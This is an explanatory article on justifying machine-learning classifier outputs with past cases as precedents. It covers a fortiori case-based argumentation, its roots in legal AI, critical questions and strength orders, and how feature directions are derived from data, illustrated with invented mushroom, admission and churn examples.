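# Explaining classifier outputs by precedent, and the critical questions that test such explanations

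## Past cases as precedents for a classifier's output

Explanation by precedent means defending a machine-learning classifier's output by citing a past case. The defender takes an earlier case with a known label, matches its features to those of the new case, and argues that the new case should get the same label. Lawyers argue from earlier judgments in this way, and most of the theory comes from artificial intelligence and law, a research field that has modelled argument from precedent since the 1980s.

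A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A binary classifier has only two classes. For example, it might predict whether a telephone customer will cancel or stay, or whether a mushroom is poisonous or edible. The class it assigns to a case is called the label (legal writers usually say "outcome"). It assigns the label based on the case's features, which are recorded properties such as the length of the customer's contract or the colour of the mushroom's cap. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, derives the rule that leads from features to label. It does this from training data, a table of past cases with their features and labels filled in.

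The trained classifier then outputs a label for a case that was not in the table, usually without a reason. Inspecting the model often doesn't reveal the reason either. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, give two causes. The model may be proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it, or it may be open, but nobody can work out a reason from its internal workings. People call both kinds of model black boxes.

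Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, take the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as their example. The tax authorities used a black-box algorithm to draw up risk profiles for benefits fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities told the families it flagged to pay the money back. European data protection law entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and lets them challenge an automated decision. But a bare fraud label gives a family no grounds on which to challenge it.

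### Showing cases instead of scoring features

Explanation by precedent is post hoc, which means that it comes after the classifier's output and does not change the classifier. It is also model-agnostic, so the explainer needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to enter a case and see the resulting label.

Many well-known post hoc methods score features. LIME varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted model that holds only near that case. SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory to give each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. A customer might learn from either that the short contract counted heavily towards "will cancel".

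Example-based methods explain a customer's result by showing the cases of other customers. Prakken and Ratsma think this gives more context and helps answer contrastive questions such as "why this label rather than that one?", because the reader can compare cases with each label. Prajescu and Confalonieri note that bare examples leave the reader to infer the underlying rule. An argument from precedent partly addresses this problem, because the defender must say which differences between the similar case and the current one matter, and then deal with them.

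The most developed method of this kind is a fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA), which Prakken and Ratsma introduced, though the name came later. "A fortiori" means "with stronger reason", as in the argument that if a weak candidate got in, a stronger one should too. The method needs a case base, a collection of labelled cases from which the defender draws precedents. This can be the training data or, as Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) add in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, an archive of earlier classifications. The focus case is the new case whose predicted label needs defending.

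AF-CBA justifies a model's label by arguing that it is defensible given the past cases. Prakken and Ratsma say explicitly that it does not reveal how the model arrived at the label. When the past cases don't settle the matter, the justification shows which further assumptions a user would have to accept, and the user may well reject them.

### Mushrooms, customers and applicants

Prakken and Ratsma tried the method on three public datasets, which later work on AF-CBA has partly reused.

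| | Mushroom | Telco Churn | Graduate Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Label share | 48% poisonous | 27% churned | 7.8% refused |
| Features | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Categorical features | 22 | 18 | 1 |
| Continuous features | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The mushroom data describe hypothetical specimens from the Agaricus and Lepiota family, and the label "poisonous" includes those that are only possibly poisonous. The churn data cover customers of a telecom company, who churn when they cancel their subscription. The admission data contain exam scores and similar information about applicants to a master's programme, and their two labels come from a cut-off on a numerical score.

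Prakken and Ratsma chose the three datasets because they differ in how closely the features determine the label. Mushrooms with the same features nearly always have the same label. Customer profiles indicate who is likely to leave, but there are many exceptions. The applicants fall somewhere in between.

Refusals make up 7.8% of 500 applicants, or 39 people. A program that admitted everybody would be right 92.2% of the time. Anyone defending a refusal has at most 39 precedents to choose from, compared with 461 for an admission. All three datasets are also smaller and tidier than a tax authority's files, so applying their results to such settings requires caution.

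### From trade secrets to customer churn

The moves in AF-CBA come from HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. HYPO generated arguments about US trade secrets law, where a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential information. Its designers faced the problem that cases can be relevantly similar even when their raw facts look unrelated. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* illustrates this with a famous line of cases. Courts held that a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn were all relevantly similar to an automobile, in that they were dangerous without looking dangerous.

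HYPO compared cases on dimensions, which are features with ordered values that favour one side more or less. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. Disclosure to more outsiders favoured the defendant more. HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases.

Its arguments ran in three steps, which Bench-Capon shows with a dispute over the manufacture of blind rivets, *USM v Marson*:

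1. The plaintiff cites *Space Aero v Darling*, a similar case that the plaintiff won.
2. The defendant distinguishes it. USM had disclosed secrets to outsiders and the *Space Aero* plaintiff had not. The defendant can also cite counterexamples, cases that are just as close to the rivet dispute but went the defendant's way. *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries* both qualify.
3. The plaintiff rebuts, by distinguishing those counterexamples in turn, by stressing strengths, or by showing that a weakness is not fatal. For the last of these, the plaintiff finds yet another case that was at least as weak on the same dimension and won anyway.

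CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed with Ashley to teach law students how to distinguish cases, replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a yes-or-no feature that always favours the same side. CATO had 26 factors and 148 cases. It also added systematic ways to play down a distinction.

Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2011), in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, work through an example that involves a cocktail. A bartender named Tony Mason told a Jack Daniel's sales representative about a drink he had invented, and about a year later the distillery was preparing a national promotion around it. Treat Mason's claim as undecided, and let him cite *Bryce*, in which a software company had also revealed its product during negotiations and had won. In both cases the plaintiff took security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential. The distillery replies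 that a competitor could reverse-engineer Mason's drink, which was not a factor in *Bryce*. Mason answers that his product was unique, and that this cancels the point. The distillery then notes that Bryce had a non-disclosure agreement and Mason had none. Mason answers that his security measures can substitute for the agreement, because CATO files both under the same more abstract factor. (The real jury found for Mason and awarded him one dollar.)

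Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, argue that reasoning from precedent carries over better to classification than to many everyday choices. Someone choosing a restaurant has no duty to choose as they did last week, and may prefer not to. But training examples can act like precedents in a settled area of law. If one red mushroom with white spots turned out to be poisonous, that may well explain why someone thinks the next one is poisonous too.

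They also mark what seems an important difference. When a court weighs two considerations, it expresses a preference that later courts have to respect. A mushroom's toxicity is a matter of causal fact, so a past mushroom is only evidence about a new one and has no authority over it. A defender who cites past mushrooms or telephone customers is relying on regularities in nature or in customers' behaviour, whereas a lawyer who cites a precedent relies on a duty to treat like cases alike.

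HYPO also had a different task, which was to build arguments for both sides of an undecided case. AF-CBA starts with the label that the classifier has already given and looks for the best defence of it. It also has far more cases to draw on, since a trained classifier normally comes with hundreds or thousands of labelled ones. Bench-Capon gives the small number of cases as one reason why HYPO could not simply fit a statistical line between the plaintiff's wins and the defendant's; another was that lawyers don't reason that way. The classifier has in effect already fitted that line, and the precedents are used instead to give people something they can inspect and dispute.

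### Argument schemes and critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton used argument schemes to state such arguments and identify their weak points. An argument scheme is a template for a common type of argument, with slots for the particulars. Each scheme has a set of critical questions, which are standard challenges to one of its premises or to the step from premises to conclusion. Walton described twenty-nine common schemes in a 1996 book, including argument from analogy and argument from precedent.

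Schemes are defeasible, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion unless there is a good reason not to. A deductively valid argument allows no such exception. *TRACE*, a 2026 proposal for auditing AI agents, describes its schemes as conferring "provisional support, not proof".

Argument from analogy is the nearest relative of explanation by precedent. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, give four critical questions for it, adapted from Walton and his co-authors. Put to the red mushroom, they come out roughly like this:

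- Are the two mushrooms really similar in the respect cited?
- Was the first one really poisonous?
- Are there differences between them that undermine the similarity?
- Is there some other mushroom that also resembles the first but is edible?

In *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013) distinguish three kinds of objection to an argument. Undermining attacks a premise ("the first mushroom was harmless"). Rebutting attacks the conclusion ("this one is edible, and here is why"). Undercutting accepts the premises but denies that they support the conclusion in this case ("this one has a different stem, so the comparison fails").

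Wyner argues in *Questions, Arguments, and Natural Language Semantics* that an answer to a critical question may defeat an argument, but the question alone does not. This matters for classifier explanations because anyone can ask whether a precedent differs in relevant ways from the case being classified. The question becomes an objection only when someone names such a difference.

Researchers now apply argument schemes to several kinds of AI output. Mahesar and Parsons (2020), in *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning*, wrote schemes and critical questions for users to probe an AI system's plan. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a protocol for moral dilemmas. A judge matches a piece of reasoning to one of thirteen Walton schemes, rewords that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma, and uses them in a dialogue with the respondent. Neither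 set of questions was designed for labels that a classifier assigns to rows of data.

### The argument, premise by premise

Call the focus case *f*, the precedent *c*, and the label that the classifier predicted *s*. The argument then goes:

1. The past case *c* has label *s*.
2. The defender knows the tendency of every feature, that is, which label becomes more appropriate as its value rises.
3. On every feature *f* is at least as strong for *s* as *c* is; or, where *f* is weaker, the features on which it is stronger compensate.
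4. No past case with the opposite label defeats the citation of *c*.

Therefore, *s* is defensible for *f*.

Suppose a classifier uses only two features, exam score and grade average, and predicts "admitted" for an applicant with a score of 320 and an average of 8.1. The defender finds a past applicant who was admitted with 310 and 8.0. Higher values favour admission on both features, so the new applicant is stronger on both and, in the terms of the formal theory, the precedent forces the label.

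If the new applicant's average were 7.8 instead of 8.1, the precedent would be better on grades, and the defender would have to claim that ten extra exam points make up for two tenths of a grade. They may, but the claim requires an assumption about how much each feature weighs, and the comparison at 8.1 did not. Trade-offs like this are the main place where explanations by precedent rely on assumptions that the data may not supply.

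An opponent might also find a past applicant who had 325 and 8.2 and was refused. That applicant is stronger than the new one on both features, whichever average we use, which makes premise 4 hard for the defender to maintain.

Wyner and colleagues state the legal version as two linked schemes, which makes it clear which step an objection challenges. The first scheme uses the precedent's outcome to infer a preference, namely that the plaintiff's shared factors outweighed the defendant's. The second applies that preference to the new case. If the precedent had extra strengths, such as Bryce's non-disclosure agreement, the objection challenges the inference to the preference, because those strengths may have decided the outcome. If the new case has extra weaknesses, such as a drink that competitors can reverse-engineer, the preference may be sound and still not apply.

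The conclusion is that the label is defensible, not that it is correct. The classifier supplies *s* but does not appear in the four premises, so the same premises would make the same label defensible even if someone had chosen it by tossing a coin.

There seems to be no standard list of critical questions for classifier explanations. Bench-Capon and Atkinson come closest, with critical questions for citing a case, distinguishing one, and placing one relative to a threshold. They mention churn, mushrooms and admissions, but they wrote the questions for trade secrets disputes. The five questions below are based on moves in this literature, mostly theirs and those of Prakken and Ratsma.

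1. Does each feature push towards the label that the argument assumes? If the defender has a direction backwards, a weakness will count as a strength. Bench-Capon and Atkinson require a "polarity premise" from anyone who distinguishes a case, for the same reason: a difference is only an objection if it makes the case weaker.
2. Is the focus case weaker than the precedent on some feature, and if so, does anything make up for it? This combines HYPO's distinguishing move with CATO's replies to it, substitution and cancellation.
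3. Is there a past case with the opposite label that speaks against the precedent? Doubts about premise 1 belong here as well, since a case that someone labelled wrongly is liable to clash with the cases around it.
4. Do the past cases settle on which side of the boundary the focus case falls? The boundary is the line between the two labels as the past cases fix it, and there is a gap in it wherever they force neither label. In one trade secrets case, about 100 recipients of the plaintiff's drawings were enough to count as disclosure to outsiders. Bench-Capon and Atkinson ask about a new case with 90. The precedent doesn't say that 100 was the minimum, so a court could still go either way.
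5. Does the argument describe the classifier? The legal lists have no counterpart to this, because a lawyer who cites *Bryce* is arguing about what the court should decide and makes no claim about the workings of a machine. Someone who receives a precedent as the explanation of a computer's output may easily take it for an account of how the computer got there.

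## When a past case settles a new one

An a fortiori argument is appealing because it needs so little information. If a new applicant is at least as good in every respect as one the university admitted last year, then the new applicant has at least as much of whatever was sufficient for admission. The defender doesn't need to know why last year's applicant got in, or how the university weighed test scores against grades.

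In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), the philosopher John Horty asked how earlier decisions can bind later courts and still leave them some freedom when circumstances are new. One of his answers, the result model, treats a past case as a set of facts with an outcome. The past case binds a later one only if the later one is at least as strong for that outcome. AF-CBA applies this model to rows of training data.

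### The model with factors

The simplest version uses only factors. Take a precedent with label *s*. It forces *s* for a new case when two conditions hold:

- the new case has every factor for *s* that the precedent has;
- the new case has no factor against *s* that the precedent lacks.

The new case may also have extra factors for *s*, or lack some of the precedent's factors against *s*. Neither difference weakens the argument for *s*, since both make *s* more appropriate.

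*A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (Prakken, 2021) illustrates this with two invented trade secrets precedents. In the deception case, the defendant had deceived the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. The plaintiff won, even though the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. In the bribery case, the defendant won despite having bribed one of the plaintiff's employees. The information was again obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it, but this plaintiff had taken no security measures.

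A new dispute involves bribery, security measures, disclosure to outsiders, and a product that competitors can reverse-engineer. The deception case does not force a win for the plaintiff, because the new dispute involves no deception and reverse-engineering is a new point against the plaintiff. Either difference would be enough on its own. The bribery case does not force a win for the defendant either, because this time the information is not obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff did take security measures. The court can therefore decide for either side.

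Prakken also points out that the result model cannot distinguish a factor that does not apply from one that is unknown. If "disclosed to outsiders" is absent from a case, the plaintiff may have told nobody, or nobody may have recorded whether the plaintiff did. This seems a real limitation for training data, where blank entries are common and often mean "unknown".

### The model with dimensions

Most training data also contain ages, scores and amounts, so the model needs a version for dimensions. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact one. The two labels are 0 and 1. Each dimension has an order on its values, where *v* ⪯ *w* means that *w* favours label 1 at least as much as *v* does. The order is reversed for label 0, and ⪯ₛ denotes the order for label *s*.

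Let *G* and *F* be the facts of two cases, without their labels, and let *G*(*d*) be the value that *G* has on dimension *d*. Then:

*G* ⪯ₛ *F* if and only if *G*(*d*) ⪯ₛ *F*(*d*) for every dimension *d*.

Facts *F* are at least as strong as facts *G* for label *s*, written *G* ⪯ₛ *F*, when they are at least as strong for *s* on every dimension. This relation is called the strength order. A case base forces *s* for *F* when it contains a case with label *s* whose facts *G* satisfy *G* ⪯ₛ *F*.

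Van Woerkom and colleagues use the example of judging the risk of reoffending on two dimensions, age and number of prior offences. They assume that being younger and having more prior offences both favour the label "high risk". If a 30-year-old with 5 prior offences has that label, the case base forces the same label for a 24-year-old with 10. The order on age is the reverse of the usual numerical order, because a lower age more strongly favours "high risk". These directions have to come from expert judgement or statistics.

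A factor is a dimension with two values, so dimensions can represent everything that factors can. Finer values can also reveal differences that a yes-or-no feature hides. In Prakken's example, the plaintiffs in the deception case and the new dispute both took security measures, so the two cases share that factor. When Prakken turns security measures into a dimension, the cases differ, because the earlier plaintiff had restricted entry by visitors while the new one had only controlled access to the premises. The new plaintiff's weaker measure is one more reason why the deception case does not settle the new dispute.

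The strength order compares cases on each dimension separately, which assumes that the effect of one dimension doesn't depend on the others. This assumption can be false. In an example that Van Woerkom and colleagues borrow, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, yet rain on a hot day may be a good reason to go. Suppose the only precedent is a cool, rainy day on which someone stayed at home. A hot, rainy day has the same reason for staying at home plus another one, so the model wrongly forces "stay at home".

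### Four applicants

The following invented example has three features. A higher test score, a higher grade average and research experience all favour admission. *A* and *C* are past applicants, and *f* and *g* are new ones.

| | Test score | Grade average | Research experience | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 310 | 8.0 | no | admitted |
| *C* | 300 | 7.5 | no | refused |
| *f* | 318 | 8.4 | yes | |
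| *g* | 322 | 7.8 | yes | |

Applicant *f* has a higher score than *A*, a higher average, and research experience that *A* lacked. So *A* forces admission for *f*.

Applicant *g* has research experience and a higher test score than *A*, but a lower grade average. That shortfall stops *A* from forcing admission, even though it is small and *g* has the highest test score in the table. *C* doesn't force a refusal either. A refused applicant forces refusal only for people who are no better on any feature, and *g* is better than *C* on all three. The past cases therefore force neither label for *g*.

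The university might have been following a simple unwritten rule, such as "admit everyone with a score of at least 310" or "admit everyone with an average of at least 8.0". Both rules admit *A* and refuse *C*, so both fit the past cases. Both also admit *f*, but only the score rule admits *g*. *A* settles the case of *f* because any rule that admits *A* and never penalises a better value must also admit *f*, however complicated the rule is and however it weighs the features.

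Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, turn the same condition into a requirement on classifiers. If a classifier gives a case a label, it must give the same label to every case that keeps all the factors for that label and adds none against it. Their classifiers can also output a question mark, for cases like *g* where either decision is consistent with the precedents. A case base can therefore classify cases by itself, if its users accept question marks for some of them. Van Woerkom and colleagues mention a system for classifying web shops that uses the model in this way to support a human decision-maker.

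An ordinary trained classifier is under no such requirement. It will output "admitted" or "refused" for *g* as it would for anyone else, and it may even refuse *f*. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) focuses on whether a given outcome is consistent with the constraint that precedents impose. Given *A*, refusing *f* is inconsistent with that constraint, but this doesn't settle whether the classifier or the argument from precedent is mistaken. Prakken and Ratsma observe that such a mismatch doesn't show that the argument is wrong, because classifiers also make errors.

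Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that a label forced by a case base stays forced when the case base grows, because the precedent that forced it is still there. Suppose the university later refuses someone with a score of 325, an average of 8.6 and research experience. *A* still forces admission for *f*, but the new case also forces refusal, so the case base is now inconsistent and the defender must deal with a counterexample.

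### Relevant differences

A relevant difference is a feature on which the focus case does not support the precedent's label at least as strongly as the precedent does. There are no relevant differences between *A* and *f*, and there is one between *A* and *g*, the grade average. There are three between *C* and *g*, because *g* is a weaker candidate for refusal than *C* on every feature. The eight extra points that *f* has over *A* and the twelve that *g* has are not relevant differences, because they only make admission more appropriate.

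Prakken proves that a case base forces a label for a focus case if and only if it contains a precedent with that label and no relevant differences from the focus case. With dimensions, this follows almost directly from the definitions, because having no relevant differences means that the focus case does not fall short of the precedent on any feature, which is what the strength order requires. With factors, the two conditions for forcing each rule out one kind of relevant difference: a helpful factor that the precedent had and the focus case lacks, and a harmful factor that is new in the focus case.

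The theorem makes the model far more useful for explanation, even though it may look like a mere rewording. The result "not forced" gives no reasons, but a set of relevant differences lists exactly the points that an opponent can raise against the citation. For *g* and *A* the list has one entry, a difference of two tenths of a grade, so anyone who cites *A* to defend admitting *g* has only that difference to explain away.

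### Strength is not similarity

Deciding a new case by precedent differs from what a nearest-neighbour classifier does. The classifier defines a distance between cases, finds the past case (or handful of past cases) closest to the new one, and copies the label.

The strength order gives different results. An applicant with a score of 340, an average of 9.8 and research experience is very different from *A*, but *A* forces their admission because every difference favours it. *A* does not force admission for an applicant with 309, 8.0 and no research experience, who is almost identical to *A* but one point short. Unlike distance, strength is not the same in both directions. *A* can force admission for *f*, but if *f* had been the precedent, it could not have forced admission for *A*.

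The two methods can even give opposite labels. Suppose the university had also refused someone with a score of 318, an average of 7.9 and research experience. That person differs from *f* only in grade average and, by any ordinary distance measure, is closer to *f* than *A* is. A nearest-neighbour classifier would label *f* as refused. *A* still forces admission, and the refusal doesn't prevent this, because *f* has a better average and the other person may well have been refused for their lower one.

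Measuring distance also requires weighing features against each other. To say whether *g* is closer to *A* or to some other applicant, someone has to decide how many test points equal a tenth of a grade, and how many points research experience is worth. The strength order never compares one feature with another, so it needs no such numbers, but it often leaves a new case undecided. A nearest-neighbour classifier always gives an answer for *g*, though the answer may depend on weights that somebody chose for convenience.

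### Choosing the best precedent

If a precedent with the predicted label has no relevant differences from the focus case, the defender can cite it and has nothing to explain. If every such precedent has relevant differences, it makes sense to cite the one that leaves the least to explain. Prakken and Ratsma define "least" by set inclusion. A precedent with the predicted label is a best precedent if there is no other precedent with that label whose relevant differences are a strict subset of its own. They also require the focus case to be at least as strong as the precedent on at least one feature, which is usually easy to satisfy.

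Set inclusion has the same virtue as the strength order, in that it needs no weights. If one precedent has all the drawbacks of another and some more besides, it is the worse one to cite, whatever the features are worth. But if each has a drawback that the other lacks, inclusion doesn't rank them at all. To see how this produces ties, add two more admitted applicants, for this comparison only, and suppose that the classifier has admitted *g* (322, 7.8, yes):

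| Admitted precedent | Test score | Grade average | Research experience | Where *g* is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 310 | 8.0 | no | grades |
| *P* | 325 | 7.6 | yes | score |
| *Q* | 326 | 8.1 | no | score and grades |

*A* and *P* tie, since neither {grades} nor {score} contains the other. Under Prakken and Ratsma's definition, *Q* is also a best precedent, although it looks clearly worse than both. They record each relevant difference together with the precedent's value, so *A*'s difference is "grades, 8.0" and *Q*'s differences are "score, 326" and "grades, 8.1". *A*'s set is not a subset of *Q*'s because 8.0 is not 8.1, and *P*'s is not a subset because its score is 325, not 326. Exact matches are rare with continuous features, so recording the values lets in many precedents that nobody would want to cite.

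In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues criticise the definition on this point. Dropping the values and comparing only the features would get rid of *Q*, but they note that this would not be enough. With 21 features, as in the churn data, one precedent could beat the focus case on a single feature and another could beat it on the other twenty. Neither set of features contains the other, so the two precedents would still tie.

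Van Woerkom and colleagues' own proposal is to choose the precedent with the fewest features on which the focus case is weaker, and to break ties by the number of features on which the precedent matches the focus case exactly. In the example, *A* and *P* have one difference each, but *P* is the better precedent because it matches *g* on research experience, while *A* matches *g* on nothing. On the three datasets from Prakken and Ratsma's experiments, this cuts the average number of best precedents from dozens to a handful. Van Woerkom and colleagues nevertheless call their definition "somewhat ad-hoc", which is fair, since counting treats a gap in grades and a gap in test scores as equally serious, a kind of judgement that set inclusion avoided, and rewarding exact matches brings similarity back in.

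The closest precedent may not be the easiest one to argue from, either. If the defender cites *A*, they can set *g*'s twelve extra points and research experience against its slightly lower average. If they cite *P*, which matches *g* exactly on research experience, that experience is no longer an advantage, and they have only two tenths of a grade to set against a three-point deficit.

The choice between tied precedents therefore matters. Prakken and Ratsma concede that when there are many best precedents, a single explanation is "somewhat arbitrary". How serious this is depends on whether the label is forced. If several precedents force admission for *f*, any of them will do, because each is sufficient by itself. The objection is stronger for *g*, whose label is not forced. A reader who sees *A* has to judge whether twelve points and some research outweigh two tenths of a grade, and a reader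 who sees *P* has to judge whether two tenths of a grade outweigh three points. Someone could reasonably accept one and reject the other, and their opinion of the same output would then depend on which precedent the program picked. Showing several of the tied precedents would help, but it would also make the explanation longer.

### Why not use the reasons behind past decisions?

In Horty's second model, the reason model, a past case also includes the court's rule, which is the set of factors the judge considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. If the judge in the deception case had said that deception alone was enough, that case would force a win for later plaintiffs who had taken no security measures, as long as there was nothing new against them. As Liu and colleagues note, the result model is the special case in which the rule lists every factor in the winner's favour.

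Prakken shows how much difference a stated reason can make with an example about tax residence. A taxpayer spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there, and the court held that their tax residence had changed. It added that with 60% earned abroad, 12 months would have been enough. The next taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% there. Under Prakken's version of the reason model the precedent forces a change of residence, because 24 is more than 12. Under the result model it does not, because 24 is less than 30. (With dimensions it takes some care to keep the two models apart. Horty's first attempt at a reason model for dimensions turned out to be equivalent to the result model, and *Modifying the reason model* proposes a repair.)

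Training data normally contain no such remarks. A row gives the features and the label, but not which features were sufficient or how low they could have gone. Van Woerkom and colleagues say this is why work that treats training examples as cases uses the result model. The choice is cautious, because every value in the precedent has to be treated as if it might have been necessary. If the admissions office had noted on *A*'s file that an average of 7.7 would have been enough with that score, *A* would have settled the case of *g* as well. Without that note, a defender of *g* has to argue that the lower average doesn't matter.

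## Whether each feature points the way the explanation assumes

*A* settled the case of *f* because higher test scores, higher grades and research experience all favour admission. Hardly anyone would dispute those directions. The argument also needs a direction for features such as a mushroom's habitat or a customer's payment method, where the direction is less clear.

In AF-CBA, the opponent cannot object that a feature points the other way, because Prakken and Ratsma assume that each feature's tendency is known from the start. Someone who doubts a tendency therefore has to find out where it came from.

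### Where the directions come from

Prakken and Ratsma took each feature's direction from the data. For numerical features, they calculated the Pearson correlation with the label, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if high values tend to occur with that label and negative if they tend to occur with the other one. If it was positive, they took higher values to favour the label. Yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, work the same way. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, used the same method on six datasets.

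Categories such as odours have no numerical order, so the method has to create one. It calculates a separate correlation for each odour (has it or not) and ranks the odours by the results. Here is an invented example with 1,000 mushrooms, half of them poisonous:

| Odour | Mushrooms | Poisonous | Share poisonous | Correlation with "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| foul | 300 | 300 | 100% | 0.65 |
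| spicy | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0.20 |
| musty | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.10 |
| none | 490 | 50 | 10% | −0.78 |

Every musty mushroom is poisonous, but "musty" ranks below "spicy" because a correlation also depends on how common the category is. Only 1% of these mushrooms are musty, so the correlation for that odour cannot exceed about 0.10. As a result, any of the 60 edible spicy mushrooms wrongly forces "edible" for a musty one that matches it on everything else.

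Van Woerkom and colleagues found the same flaw in real data, the COMPAS dataset, which records whether convicts reoffended within two years. In its race feature, 0.4% of people are "Asian" and 34% are "Caucasian". Ranking the categories by correlation made "Caucasian" the one least associated with reoffending and put "Asian" a little over halfway up. But 28% of Asian convicts reoffended, compared with 40% of Caucasian convicts, and ranking by these rates puts "Asian" lowest and "Caucasian" a little over halfway up.

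Readers of an explanation may never see these rankings. In one of Prakken and Ratsma's examples, the classifier labels a fishy-smelling mushroom "poisonous", and the program cites a poisonous precedent with "no relevant differences". The two mushrooms match on 17 of the 21 features shown, but the new one's cap is knobbed instead of convex and smooth instead of scaly, its stalk is pink instead of white above the ring, and it grew among leaves instead of in woods. To treat all four differences as irrelevant, the program must have ranked "knobbed" at least as high as "convex" for "poisonous", "leaves" at least as high as "woods", and so on. The explanation doesn't justify any of these rankings.

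Van Woerkom and colleagues replaced correlation with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of label 1 from all the features together:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ))

The sign of the coefficient βᵢ then gives the direction of feature *x*ᵢ. For categories, the method ranks the coefficients instead of the correlations. Fitting the coefficients together matters when features are correlated. In a churn explanation from Prakken and Ratsma, a lower total bill counts as a reason to expect the customer to leave, while a lower monthly bill counts as a reason to expect them to stay. Total bills grow with every month of membership, so the first direction probably reflects how long people have been customers. A regression that also includes length of membership can, in principle, separate its effect from that of the total bill.

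To compare the methods, van Woerkom and colleagues counted the consistent cases, those for which no other case forces the opposite label. They also counted the cases whose own label no other case forces. Subtracting these from the total gives the last two columns.

| Dataset (duplicates removed) | Consistent, Pearson | Consistent, logistic | Own label forced by another case, Pearson | Own label forced by another case, logistic |
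|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (7,010) | 59.2% | 95.6% | 5,751 | 1,001 |
| Admission (500) | 80.2% | 91.2% | 459 | 410 |
| Mushroom (8,124) | 98.8% | 100% | 8,101 | 8,101 |

They take the higher consistency as a sign that logistic regression is the better method, and Peters and colleagues adopted it in 2026. The churn figures make this less convincing, because consistency rose by 36 percentage points while the share of customers whose correct label is forced by another customer fell from 82% to 14%. If no customer forced a label for any other, the data would be perfectly consistent but the method would be useless. Van Woerkom and colleagues themselves leave open how to measure success.

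### Features without a fixed direction

Both methods give each feature one direction for the whole case base. Some features don't have one.

Prakken and Ratsma mention that their model cannot represent blood pressure, since low and high values both indicate disease and normal ones indicate health. Suppose high blood pressure is the more common problem in the training data, so the model treats higher values as favouring "ill". The precedent of a healthy patient with a systolic pressure of 120 then forces the outcome "healthy" for an otherwise identical patient with a pressure of 70.

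In other cases the direction depends on another feature, as with rain and heat in the jogging example. Prakken and Ratsma give another example, in which a purple colour makes a mushroom more likely to be edible only if the mushroom is large. The following invented numbers go a step further and make purple a bad sign in small mushrooms:

| | Brown | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 of 40 edible (50%) | 36 of 40 edible (90%) |
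| Small | 16 of 40 edible (40%) | 1 of 10 edible (10%) |
| All | 36 of 80 edible (45%) | 37 of 50 edible (74%) |

Across all 130 mushrooms, purple correlates positively with "edible" (0.28), so the method treats purple as favouring "edible". Any of the 16 edible small brown mushrooms therefore forces the label "edible" for a new small purple one, because the two are the same size and purple supposedly makes the case stronger. But nine of the ten small purple mushrooms in the table are poisonous.

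Those nine could at least serve as counterexamples. If the case base contained no small purple mushrooms, the argument would look flawless, with a precedent that has no relevant differences and no counterexamples against it.

Logistic regression doesn't solve this. It still gives purple a positive coefficient, because it has only one coefficient for purple and 40 of the 50 purple mushrooms are large. It can correct for features that overlap, but not for a feature whose effect depends on another feature, unless someone adds a term for the combination.

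A more flexible classifier, such as a random forest, may well learn that purple is a bad sign in small mushrooms. It would then classify the new mushroom correctly, but the explanation would rest on a false premise. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their method may therefore be less suitable for non-linear models, and they leave the question to future work.

### Tests on data with a known rule

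It is hard to tell whether a feature's tendency is correct in real data, because the rule behind the labels is unknown. Van Woerkom and colleagues therefore also used datasets whose labels follow a written rule. Most came from Steging, Renooij and Verheij, who used them in 2021 to test whether machine learning could recover the rules. Van Woerkom and colleagues assigned the tendencies statistically, as they would for any other dataset, and counted the consistent cases. They also used Z3, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, to compare the forced labels with the rule for every possible case, including those not in the data.

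| Dataset | Cases | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending, labels from a rule | 907 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit, all 12 features | 99,988 | 71.1% (Pearson), 48.5% (logistic) |
| Welfare benefit, 4 features | 32,876 | 67.3% (Pearson), 66% (logistic) |
| Welfare benefit without sex, patient type and distance | 96,348 | 100% |

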